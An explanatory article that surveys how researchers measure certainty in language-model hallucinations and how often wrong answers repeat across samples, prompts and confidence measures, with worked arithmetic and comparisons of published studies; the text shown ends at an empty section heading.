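# Measured prevalence of high-certainty hallucinations in language models

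## What counts as a high-certainty error and how certainty is measured

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. These models often get facts wrong, and researchers call the false statements hallucinations. Many hallucinations are unstable, meaning that the model gives a different wrong answer when asked the same question again. A high-certainty hallucination, or high-certainty error, is a false answer that the model gives with high probability, repeats every time, or gives with a high confidence figure. The prevalence of these errors matters because much of the software for detecting hallucinations looks for answers that vary.

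In an example from *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026), LLaDA 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was asked three times for the title of Charles Dickens's final, unfinished novel. It answered *Bleak House* each time. Dickens finished that book in 1853; the correct answer is *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*. A second model, Dream 7B, also got the question wrong, but it gave three different answers: "Tale of Our Time", *Bleak House* and "Dombey". Repeating the question would therefore give a user reason to doubt Dream's answers, but it would make LLaDA's wrong answer seem more reliable.

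### Errors, greedy answers and samples

Most studies take their questions from a benchmark with an answer key, such as the trivia collection TriviaQA, and compare the model's answers with the key. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as any factually incorrect output and counts every answer that differs from the key as one.

Other rules for counting errors are looser or stricter. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a second language model to judge whether each answer meant the same as the answer key, and left refusals out of the count. Darshan and colleagues counted a question as an error only if none of the three answers contained the right one. Under their rule, Llama 3.1 8B made a repeated error when it replied three times that there are several St George's Cathedrals and it could not determine the religion of the one in question,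 though this is closer to a refusal than to a false statement. The rule also excludes every question on which a model gave both wrong and right answers, which probably raises the share of the remaining errors that are repeated.

A model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Most of the models in this literature work from left to right, but LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which fill in a whole answer over many passes. The greedy answer is the one the model gives if the software always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so repeated runs can differ.

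Temperature controls how random sampling is. A token with raw score z has probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at temperature 1 would have probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the sampled answer becomes the greedy one. Ten identical answers are therefore weaker evidence of certainty at a low temperature than at a high one.

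Tan and colleagues grade the greedy answer because it reflects the model's best choice and others can reproduce it. They then use random samples to check how stable that answer is.

### Token probability

The simplest measure of certainty uses the model's own token probabilities. There are several ways to do this, and they can give quite different numbers for the same answer. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.50, 0.98 and 0.99. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.49. Products shrink as answers get longer, so Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, average the logarithms of the token probabilities and take the exponential, which gives 0.79 here.

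Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, would score the same answer 0.50 because they use only the probability of the answer's first token, skipping filler such as "The answer is". They leave out later tokens because these tend to have high probability whether or not the answer is right. For example, once a model has produced "Bleak", "House" is almost certain to follow. They also try a variant that measures the gap in probability between the top two candidates for the first token.

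In one case, the researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model (one trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation). They asked it what gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off, after a preface in the voice of a child with a big school project. The model answered hydrogen gas, with a probability of 0.98. The right answer is hydrogen chloride, which the model had given when asked without the preface.

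Token entropy is a related score that measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens at each position. All these scores share the weakness that they measure uncertainty about wording. A model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" looks uncertain at the level of tokens even though both answers state the same fact.

### Semantic entropy and sample agreement

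Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to get around this. The procedure starts by sampling several answers to one question; they used ten. The next step groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, that is, if a reader who knows the question could infer either one from the other. A smaller language model makes these comparisons, and when the researchers checked it against 300 hand-labelled cases it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. The last step adds up the probabilities of the answers within each group c to get p(c), and computes

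SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c).

"Semantic Uncertainty" gives an example in which a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Ordinary entropy counts these as three different answers and is 0.94. Semantic entropy merges the first two because they mean the same thing, and is 0.33.

There is also a version that needs no access to the model's probabilities. As *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) describes it, p(c) is then just the fraction of samples that land in group c, which makes it easy to work by hand. If ten samples all mean the same thing, there is one group with p = 1, and because log 1 = 0 the semantic entropy is zero. If they split 7/2/1 over three meanings, then

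SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms; in base 2, the same split gives 1.16 bits. Ten samples with ten different meanings would give the maximum entropy for ten samples, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

Kuhn and colleagues instead estimated the entropy as the unweighted average of −log p(c) over the groups, and Simhi and colleagues used the same formula in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it gives 1.42 instead of 0.80, so values from different papers are not always comparable. Both formulas give zero when a single group has all the probability. The hydrochloric acid answer scored about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ over samples at temperature 1, which is zero apart from rounding, because every sample landed in the same group.

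The grouping step sometimes merges answers that differ in meaning, which overstates how much the answers agree, and sometimes separates answers that agree, which understates it. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by OATML, the Oxford research group behind the method, gives an example of each. On a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, the software grouped "brain" with "central nervous system", although only one of them is right. On another question, it separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year.

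Sample agreement is a simpler score computed from the same samples. Xu and colleagues define it as the percentage of answers that match the most common one, so the 7/2/1 split scores 0.7. It ignores how the remaining answers are spread. Splits of 7/3 and 7/1/1/1 both score 0.7, although their semantic entropies are 0.61 and 0.94. Full agreement always corresponds to zero entropy, because both mean that all the answers fall into one group.

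Papers differ widely in how much agreement they require before counting an error as repeated. Tan and colleagues call a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error only if all 15 samples drawn at temperature 0.5 match it in meaning. Darshan and colleagues require only a majority of three answers to agree. They counted a repeated error when Dream 7B gave "Hollywood", "Los Angeles" and "Los Angeles" as the city where the Oscar statuettes are made (the answer key has Chicago).

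The results also depend on the test for whether two answers are the same. Darshan and colleagues first grouped answers by shared words, then regrouped them by mutual entailment. Regrouping moved between 15% and 47% of the wrong answers from one class to the other, depending on the model and dataset, and lowered the repeated share in every case.

Token-based and sample-based certainty scores can also conflict. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question on which Qwen 0.5B, a very small model, gave the wrong answer, D, with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.922 bits. A model that puts nearly all its probability on D should produce D nearly every time under the same settings, so the two figures were probably measured under different settings. A study would have counted this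 error as high-certainty if it relied on token entropy, but not if it relied on sampling.

### Stated confidence

The remaining approach is to ask the model how confident it is. Xu and colleagues do this in two ways. In one, they prompt the model for an answer and a confidence percentage together. In the other, they get the answer first, then show the model the question and its answer in a second prompt and ask how confident it is, from 0 to 100%. This approach works with any chatbot, including those whose developers keep the token probabilities private. However, the percentage is also generated text and may not track those probabilities. Simhi and colleagues note in *HACK* that such self-reports are often unreliable.

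A method called P(True) combines this approach with token probability. The researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and records the probability the model gave to "True" rather than the word it outputs.

Unanimity is the only one of these scores with a natural threshold for certainty, so studies that use the others have to choose one. Xu and colleagues use the average score of the correct answers. Simhi and colleagues, in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, use the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. The total number of high-certainty errors depends on both the threshold and the number of samples.

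### Three quantities that all go by the name of prevalence

Even with the measure and the threshold fixed, the prevalence of high-certainty errors can be calculated in at least three ways, depending on the denominator. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 questions, and an answer counts as certain if all the samples agree with it.

| | Unanimous | Not unanimous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
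| Right | 600 | 150 | 750 |
| Wrong | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

The share of errors is 50 out of 250, or 20%. This is the figure that matters to someone building a detector, because a search for disagreement will miss these errors. The share of answers is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%, which is how often a user would run into such an error. The error rate among certain answers is 50 out of 650, or 7.7%, which a user can use to judge how far to trust an answer that came out the same every time.

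All three quantities are legitimate, but they are easy to confuse. Xu and colleagues report two of them. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability, high-certainty errors made up 20.8% of errors and 8.3% of answers. The second figure is the first multiplied by the model's overall error rate of 39.8%. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) report the third quantity in *Semantic Energy*, where they write that, in some datasets, nearly half of the answers with unanimous samples are wrong. This doesn't mean that nearly half of all errors have unanimous samples.

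The quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose a better model gets only 100 of the 1,000 questions wrong, 40 of them unanimously. High-certainty errors have then doubled as a share of errors, to 40%, but fallen as a share of all answers, to 4%.

### How researchers score detectors

A detector is any method that gives each answer a score meant to be higher when the answer is wrong. Semantic entropy and low token probability can both serve as detectors. The usual measure of a detector's performance is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

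A detector can have a good overall AUROC and still do worse than chance on unanimous errors, as the invented model above shows. If the detector flags an answer whenever the samples disagree, it flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Given a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, it ranks them correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and ties with probability 0.32. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.80. But the detector never flags the 50 unanimous errors, while it flags a fifth of the right answers, so its AUROC on those errors is only 0.40. On the other 200 errors it is 0.90. The overall 0.80 is the average of these two figures, weighted by the number of errors in each group.

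Ma and colleagues encountered the limiting case with real models when they kept only the questions on which all samples had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

### The errors that semantic entropy leaves out

Semantic entropy became widely known through a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, who aimed it at one kind of error they call confabulation. A confabulating model makes something up for no particular reason, and its answer changes when one asks again with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random draws). OATML says the method won't catch cases where training has given the model wrong facts or a wrong style of reasoning, cases where training doesn't carry over to a new setting, or deliberate deception. The group thinks these involve different mechanisms and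 need different solutions. In the University of Oxford's press release for the paper, *Major research into 'hallucinating' generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, Farquhar said that if a model "makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that".

Some benchmarks consist largely of questions that tend to produce high-certainty errors. TruthfulQA, for instance, asks about common misconceptions, which models pick up from human writing. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that average semantic entropy on TruthfulQA is close to zero for both right answers (0.060) and wrong ones (0.115), and that it distinguishes between them with an AUROC of only 0.58.

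The exclusion is a reasonable choice of scope, but it doesn't establish how many errors are excluded. OATML describes confabulation as a major component of model errors but gives no figure for the rest. Tan and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier detectors that rely on consistency, whose designers acknowledged that repeated errors would go undetected but did not systematically examine how common they were. A detector that ignores these errors misses very little if they are 2% of a model's errors, but a great deal if they are half. Their share has to be measured, because it doesn't follow from the definition of confabulation.

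## Counts of wrong answers that repeat across samples

The most direct way to measure this share is to ask a model the same questions several times and count the wrong answers that repeat. Darshan and colleagues did this in September 2026 with four instruction-tuned models. LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B are diffusion models, while Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B generate text from left to right. The questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article) and PopQA (which asks, for example, what sport a certain athlete plays). Each model answered every question three times, with the same settings but different random seeds.

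### Repeated errors in four small models

An error in this study is a set of three wrong answers, and it counts as repeated if at least two of them agree. The researchers call repeated errors "Ghost" hallucinations and the others "Flickering". The table gives the share of errors that are repeated under each of the study's two tests of agreement, first shared words and then mutual entailment.

| Model | Dataset | Questions | Errors, % of questions | Repeated, % of errors (shared words) | Repeated, % of errors (entailment) |
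|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | TriviaQA | 1,000 | 50.0 | 77.4 | 43.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | HotpotQA | 800 | 72.2 | 69.9 | 43.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | PopQA | 1,050 | 61.9 | 65.1 | 19.7 |
| Dream 7B | TriviaQA | 200 | 49.5 | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Dream 7B | HotpotQA | 200 | 75.5 | 28.5 | 11.3 |
| Dream 7B | PopQA | 200 | 61.0 | 16.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 400 | 36.8 | 76.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA | 400 | 63.2 | 59.7 | 30.0 |
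| Qwen2.5 7B | PopQA | 400 | 54.0 | 58.8 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 800 | 29.1 | 66.5 | 41.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 800 | 71.0 | 62.5 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PopQA | 800 | 49.6 | 65.0 | 56.4 |

When answers are matched by shared words, repeated errors make up 59% to 77% of all errors for LLaDA, Qwen and Llama, but only 16% to 30% for Dream. Multiplied by the error rate, this comes to between 10% of all questions for Dream on PopQA and about 50% for LLaDA on HotpotQA. Dream's figures come from only 200 questions per dataset. On PopQA, 20 of its 122 errors were repeated (16.4%), so a few questions could change that figure by several percentage points.

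### The same questions put to two models

Dream and LLaDA answered the same 600 questions, so question difficulty doesn't explain Dream's low share. Both models got 347 of the questions wrong, and those errors split as follows.

| | Dream repeated | Dream varied |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA repeated | 67 | 181 |
| LLaDA varied | 17 | 82 |

On 181 questions, LLaDA repeated its error across samples while Dream's errors varied, and the reverse happened on only 17. If both directions were equally common, the probability of a split this uneven would be about 8 × 10⁻³⁶. Refusals explain very little of the difference. LLaDA repeated one wrong answer on 96.7% of the 181 questions, usually with some change of wording. Dream mostly gave different wrong answers on those 181 questions.

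Whether a model repeats an error seems to depend less on the question than on the model. Dream repeated its error on 27% of the questions where LLaDA repeated its own (67 of 248), and on 17% of those where LLaDA did not (17 of 99). Tan and colleagues also found little overlap between larger models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small counterexample from 46 questions in GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude sometimes chose the same wrong option, both with high confidence. But there were only 12 shared errors, and the result was not statistically significant.

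A diffusion model's effects are also hard to separate from those of the program that samples from it. The programs that Darshan and colleagues used have no temperature setting, so LLaDA and Dream may have produced their answers with different amounts of randomness, which could explain some of the gap between the two models.

### Two rules that raise the repeated share

This study sets a low bar for agreement, counting a wrong answer as repeated if it appears in two of three samples. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between two wrong answers. Two of any three samples must then agree, so the error always counts as repeated, even though neither answer is more likely than the other. If all three samples had to agree, the error would count a quarter of the time. If the study took ten samples and all ten had to agree, it would count about once in 500 attempts.

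Dropping every question that has a right answer among its samples can also greatly raise the measured share of stable errors, meaning wrong answers that repeat across samples. In an invented example, a model gives the same wrong answer every time to each of 100 questions. On another 100, each sample is right half the time, and no wrong answer repeats. A study that graded one sample per question would find about 150 errors, 67% of them stable. A study that kept only questions with three wrong answers in three samples would keep all 100 stable errors but only an eighth of the other questions, or about 12, so the stable share would rise to 89%.

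This rule can also lower the measured rate of repeated errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer twice and the right answer once, the study drops the question, which would otherwise have counted as a repeated error. The rule probably still raises the rate overall, because it never drops an error that recurs in every sample.

### How the number of samples sets the count

The required number of matching samples affects the count more than either rule does, and its effect can be calculated exactly. Suppose a model gives its most common wrong answer to a question with probability p each time. Samples are independent once the question and settings are fixed, so two samples both give that answer with probability p², and all k samples give it with probability pᵏ.

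The probability of meeting the two-out-of-three rule is the sum of two cases. All three samples give the favoured answer with probability p³. Exactly two give it with probability 3p²(1 − p), because the odd one out can come first, second or third. The total is 3p² − 2p³.

| p | At least 2 of 3 | All 3 | All 5 | All 10 | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
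| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

A wrong answer that a model gives nine times out of ten will count as repeated 97% of the time if at least two of three samples must match, but only 21% of the time if all 15 must match, as Tan and colleagues require. To have an even chance of counting as repeated, a wrong answer needs a probability of 0.50 under the two-of-three rule, 0.93 if ten samples must all match, and about 0.955 if 15 must.

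The repeated share in a whole study is the average of these probabilities over all the model's errors, so it depends on how p varies between errors. Suppose p were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of pᵏ would be 1/(k + 1), which is 25% for three unanimous samples, 9% for ten and 6% for 15. Under the two-out-of-three rule, the share would be 50%. The same model making the same errors could therefore have a repeated share of 50% in one paper and 6% in another. Real errors are unlikely to follow this pattern exactly, and the share falls less as k grows if more of them have a p close to 1.

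If each sample gives the favoured answer with probability p, all k samples give it with probability pᵏ. Unless p is exactly 1, pᵏ keeps falling towards zero as k grows, so a share that depends on unanimity always needs to be reported with its number of samples. The fraction of samples that give the favoured answer converges to p instead.

With only three samples, though, that fraction is a rough estimate. Darshan and colleagues checked this by drawing 18 samples from LLaDA on each of 150 questions. The agreement score from three samples differed from the 18-sample score by about 0.14 on average. They also labelled each error as repeated or varying, and about 79% of the labels stayed the same when they used all 18 samples instead of three.

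Ten samples, the usual number for semantic entropy, can make a model look more certain than it is. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared estimates from small samples with estimates from 100, using five models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. The standard calculation underestimated entropy on average, because small samples often miss rarer meanings. If a model has more than four possible meanings, and the second is half as common as the first, the third a third as common and so on, one should expect ten samples to miss at least one. Some errors with zero entropy after ten samples would therefore show a second meaning after 100.

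### Temperature

Temperature changes p. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.90 at temperature 1 and its only competitor has 0.10, the favoured answer's probability rises to 0.988 at temperature 0.5. The probability that 15 samples all give that answer rises from 0.21 to 0.83. Tan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5, so their rule of 15 unanimous samples is less strict than it would be at temperature 1.

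Darshan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 for Qwen and Llama with nucleus sampling, a common setting that keeps only the most probable tokens at each step, just enough to reach a total probability of 0.95. A token with a probability above 0.95 is therefore the only one kept. Its p becomes exactly 1, so further samples would never reveal an alternative.

*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes that commercial services such as OpenAI's typically report token probabilities at temperature 1, whatever temperature the samples used. In the example above, the service would report 0.90 for an answer that the sampler picks 98.8% of the time.

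The few direct tests of temperature mostly agree with the arithmetic. Simhi and colleagues report in *HACK* that, by semantic entropy, even more of the Mistral models' hallucinations counted as certain at temperature 0.5 than at 1. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2, and the share of HotpotQA questions on which all the samples had the same meaning fell from 89% to 79%, counting right and wrong answers together. That drop is fairly small for such a wide range, which suggests either that most of these answers had a p close to 1 or that the test for equal meaning was lenient.

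### The test for equal meaning

All of the calculations above assume that a researcher can tell when two answers are the same, and this is a large source of disagreement between counts. When Darshan and colleagues switched from matching answers by shared words to matching them by entailment, the repeated share on PopQA fell from 65.1% to 19.7% for LLaDA, but only from 65.0% to 56.4% for Llama.

The ranking of the models survives this change on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but on PopQA LLaDA drops from the highest share to the third highest, behind Llama and Qwen. The researchers' statement that the ranking survives is therefore not true for every dataset. Dream has the lowest share on every dataset under both tests, so this part of the result looks solid.

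The two tests can also give similar totals while counting different errors as repeated. On PopQA, Llama's repeated share fell by only 8.6 points from one test to the other, but 39.3% of its errors changed class. This means about 24% of its errors stopped counting as repeated and about 15% started to.

Both tests make mistakes. The word-based test requires two answers to share about half of their distinct words, so it would probably treat "the 1998 FIFA World Cup" and "the 2002 FIFA World Cup" as the same answer. The entailment test compares the first sentence of each response, and a harmless extra detail can make it separate answers that agree. For example, it would separate "He played baseball in Japan" from "He played baseball" because the first entails the second but the second doesn't entail the first. The true shares probably lie between the two columns of the table.

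Pawar and colleagues used a third kind of test and got much higher numbers. They usually drew ten samples at temperature 1 from GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. The share of wrong answers whose samples all had the same meaning ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous trivia questions, to 99% on a set of financial summaries they built. It is hard for ten samples to agree, so 99% would be remarkable.

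The likely explanation is how the test grouped responses. The researchers converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its general meaning, and grouped responses whose embeddings were similar enough. This works poorly when an error consists of one wrong detail. In one of their examples, a model gave the right day and month but put 2021 instead of 2022. Two samples that differed only in the year would have very similar embeddings and could easily end up in one group. The problem is worse for the financial summaries, because every response summarises the same text, so most of the content will match regardless of the errors. The 99% is therefore weak evidence that the models repeated the same false statement. The 39% is more credible, since AmbigQA answers are shorter and the researchers set a stricter similarity threshold there.

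Tests that are too strict cause the opposite problem. McCabe and colleagues note that this can offset the underestimate of semantic entropy that comes from drawing few samples. The two biases won't cancel in general, because one depends on the number of samples and the other on how much a model varies its phrasing.

### Stability when the prompt changes

The measurements so far keep the prompt fixed and sample repeatedly. In *Rethinking Hallucinations* (February 2026), Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi instead varied the prompt and did no sampling. They tested 16 open models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. For each question, they recorded the option with the highest average token probability, so the same prompt always produces the same choice. They use the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where different prompts lead to different answers on individual questions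 while overall accuracy stays about the same.

The researchers paraphrased the prompts only for Wiki-FACTOR, where a model has to pick the factually correct continuation of a Wikipedia passage. They used a paraphrasing model and did not check that its versions kept the original meaning. For Med-HALT, a collection of medical exam questions, they shuffled the order of the answer options. For TruthfulQA, they shuffled the six example questions and answers that come before the real question.

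| Benchmark | What changed | Versions of each prompt | Questions on which the choice changed, % (range over 16 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-HALT | Order of answer options | 20 | 31–70 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | Wording | 10 | 37–48 |
| TruthfulQA | Order of examples | 50 | 14–23 |

On Med-HALT, ten of the 16 models changed their choice on more than half of the questions. These changes did not show up in accuracy scores. For example, Llama 2 13B Chat scored 34.8% with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points between versions, but it changed its choice on 60.5% of the questions.

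These percentages include questions that a model got right, and a question counts if the model's choice changes in even one of 20 orderings. This is as strict as requiring 20 unanimous samples. If a model picked the same option on 90% of orderings, and the orderings behaved like independent draws, the chance of at least one change in 20 would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. TruthfulQA has the lowest percentages even though its 50 orderings gave each model the most chances to change its choice.

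To classify individual errors, Ganesh and colleagues used a less strict score, the probability that two randomly chosen versions of a prompt lead to the same choice. They call an error "prompt-agnostic" if this probability is at least 0.8. A model that picks one wrong option on 18 of 20 orderings and another on the remaining two scores 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so its error counts as stable. The same question also counts toward the "over 50%" on which the model is inconsistent, so that figure doesn't imply that most errors on Med-HALT are unstable. By the less strict score, most errors on TruthfulQA were stable, while Med-HALT had a much higher share of unstable answers.

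One Med-HALT question describes a pregnant woman with fever and joint pain whose doctors test her for Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version made the same error on it, and the two errors would count the same in an ordinary benchmark score. When the researchers shuffled the options, Llama 3 8B switched between answers, but the instruction-tuned version always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy.

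### Why the two kinds of stability can differ

Resampling measures the probability p of an answer to one prompt. Changing the prompt tests whether the most probable answer stays the same, whether its p is 0.99 or 0.40. A wrong answer can appear in nearly every sample from one prompt but change when the prompt changes, or it can remain the most probable answer across prompts while appearing in fewer than half the samples from each.

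Suppose a model favours whichever option comes second in a list, choosing it with a probability of 0.98. If the options stay in a fixed order, ten samples will all agree 82% of the time. If the options are shuffled so that a different one comes second, the model gives a different answer. The hydrochloric acid error described earlier is similar because it was stable across samples but depended on the schoolchild's preface.

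In the opposite case, a model gives one wrong option a probability of 0.60 under every version of the prompt. A method that records the most probable option will find the same error every time. But the probability that ten samples all give that option is only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so a sampling study would class the error as varying.

Rewording can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), a model gave a wrong answer to at least one of several paraphrases for many of the questions it had answered correctly. The paraphrases came from a model built to probe for this weakness, so ordinary users would probably see these errors less often. A count based on one wording per question will still miss errors that appear only under another wording and include some that would disappear if the user rephrased the question.

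## Counts based on token probability and stated confidence

Token probability and stated confidence require only one answer to each question, while resampling requires several. In March 2025, Xu and colleagues compared both scores with agreement among sampled answers. They tested instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches.

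### Five measures applied to the same errors

Xu and colleagues call a wrong answer a "delusion" if its confidence score is higher than the average for the model's right answers on the same dataset. They apply every measure to the same greedy answers, so a model's errors stay the same and only the scores change. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA.

| Measure | High-certainty errors, % of errors (raw scores) | % of errors (rank-normalised scores) | % of all answers (raw scores) |
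|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 20.8 | 22.8 | 8.3 |
| Sample agreement | 32.1 | 32.1 | 12.8 |
| P(True) | 48.6 | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| Stated confidence, given with the answer | 77.8 | 77.8 | 31.0 |
| Stated confidence, given in a second prompt | 76.7 | 77.0 | 30.6 |

With raw scores, high-certainty errors make up between a fifth and more than three quarters of this model's errors. On Natural Questions, the range is 27.6% to 66.0%.

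The measures rank differently across models. On TriviaQA, stated confidence also gave the highest counts for Llama 3.1 8B (up to 69.1% of errors) and Mistral 7B (up to 92.0%), but agreement, rather than token probability, gave the lowest. For Qwen2.5-72B, stated confidence gave 28% to 30%, while P(True) gave 71.9%.

### What a relative threshold can show

This threshold varies by model, dataset and measure. An error with a score of 0.85 counts if the model's right answers average 0.80, but not if they average 0.90. The resulting share measures how many errors look at least as certain as a typical right answer from the same model. It doesn't measure how many have a probability above 0.9 or any other fixed level, and two models with the same share may have very different scores.

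The share of errors counted as high-certainty also depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. If the score were pure noise, with the same symmetric distribution for right and wrong answers, half of the wrong answers would score above the average right answer and count as high-certainty. Xu and colleagues don't report how many right answers pass the threshold, so readers can't calculate the error rate among high-certainty answers from their figures.

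A few very low scores among the right answers can push the share up further by lowering the average used as the threshold. If nine right answers score about 0.99 and a tenth scores 0.09, the average is 0.90. A wrong answer that scores 0.95 then passes the threshold, even though nine of the ten right answers score higher.

To address this problem, Xu and colleagues use rank normalisation, which replaces each score with its rank among all of the model's scores. In the example, the wrong answer ranks second from the bottom out of 11, below the right answers' average rank of 6.4, so the error no longer counts. For Qwen2.5-7B, this step cuts the share under P(True) from 48.6% to 19.2%, which suggests that low outliers caused much of the raw figure. It hardly changes the share under token probability. Agreement and stated confidence take only a few distinct values, so many answers tie, and ranking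 can't separate them.

After ranking, the shares under token probability, agreement and P(True) lie between 19% and 32%. Only stated confidence still gives a much higher count.

Some evidence suggests that the threshold separates errors that behave differently. Xu and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to answer "I don't know" if it had no information on a question. The model then declined to answer 4.3% of the TriviaQA questions on which it had made high-certainty errors and 18.8% of those on which it had made other errors. Under the most cautious of their six prompts, the figures were 40.3% and 69.7%. A somewhat higher or lower threshold would probably produce a similar gap, so this doesn't show that the average certainty of right answers is the best threshold.

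### Why stated confidence gives such high counts

Small models tend to report nearly the same confidence for every answer. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models, including Qwen2.5-7B, 524 TriviaQA questions and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. On average, the models reported confidence of 95 or more for 91.7% of their answers, and two never reported less than 50.

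Xu and colleagues' threshold works badly on scores like these. A model might report 100% confidence for 92% of its right answers and 92% of its wrong ones, and 80% for the rest. Its right answers would average 98.4%, so 92% of its errors would score above that average and count as high-certainty. If the same model reported 100% every time, no error could score above the average, and the count would fall to zero. The 77% for Qwen2.5-7B therefore mostly reflects how the model uses the scale.

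Cacioli also found that token probability explained only about 6% of the variation in stated confidence for the median model. The models' average stated confidence was lower on questions that more of them got wrong, but one model's stated confidence in a single answer is a very weak indicator of whether that answer is right.

Stated confidence can be much higher than token probability on hard questions. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten options each. The models got 16% to 29% right, and their average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than their average token probability. On four easier benchmarks, stated confidence often matched accuracy at least as well as token probability did.

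In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on the answer. They gave five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters an answer to each question and had them fill in only the confidence figure. On average, the models gave the reference answer only 5.6 points more confidence than a wrong answer from another model. The two answers got the same figure in 46% of these pairs, and the wrong answer got the higher figure in 22%.

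An answer's token probability depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang took a fixed set of answers and calculated their token probabilities under different prompts. The average was 0.149 when the answers followed the plain question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them. A threshold based on the model's own right answers would adjust for a general rise, but the ranking of the answers changed too. As a detector, token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 with the plain question and 0.757 with the original prompt. Two studies could therefore class different errors as high-certainty even if they used the same model, answers and rule.

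Most users never ask for a confidence figure and see only the model's wording. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five newer open models, the smallest with 27 billion parameters. They asked 142 factual questions, each with and without a key detail, and classified the wording of each answer. Of the wrong answers, 24.7% contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might", 73.2% were plain or mildly qualified statements, and 2.1% used emphatic words such as "definitely".

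The share of errors that are confidently worded is therefore 75% if every answer without a hedge counts as confident, and 2% if only emphatic ones do. Wording is also a weak guide to accuracy. The models hedged 11.1% of their right answers, and 40.2% of the answers without a hedge were wrong, though the incomplete questions raise that error rate.

### Averaging several measures

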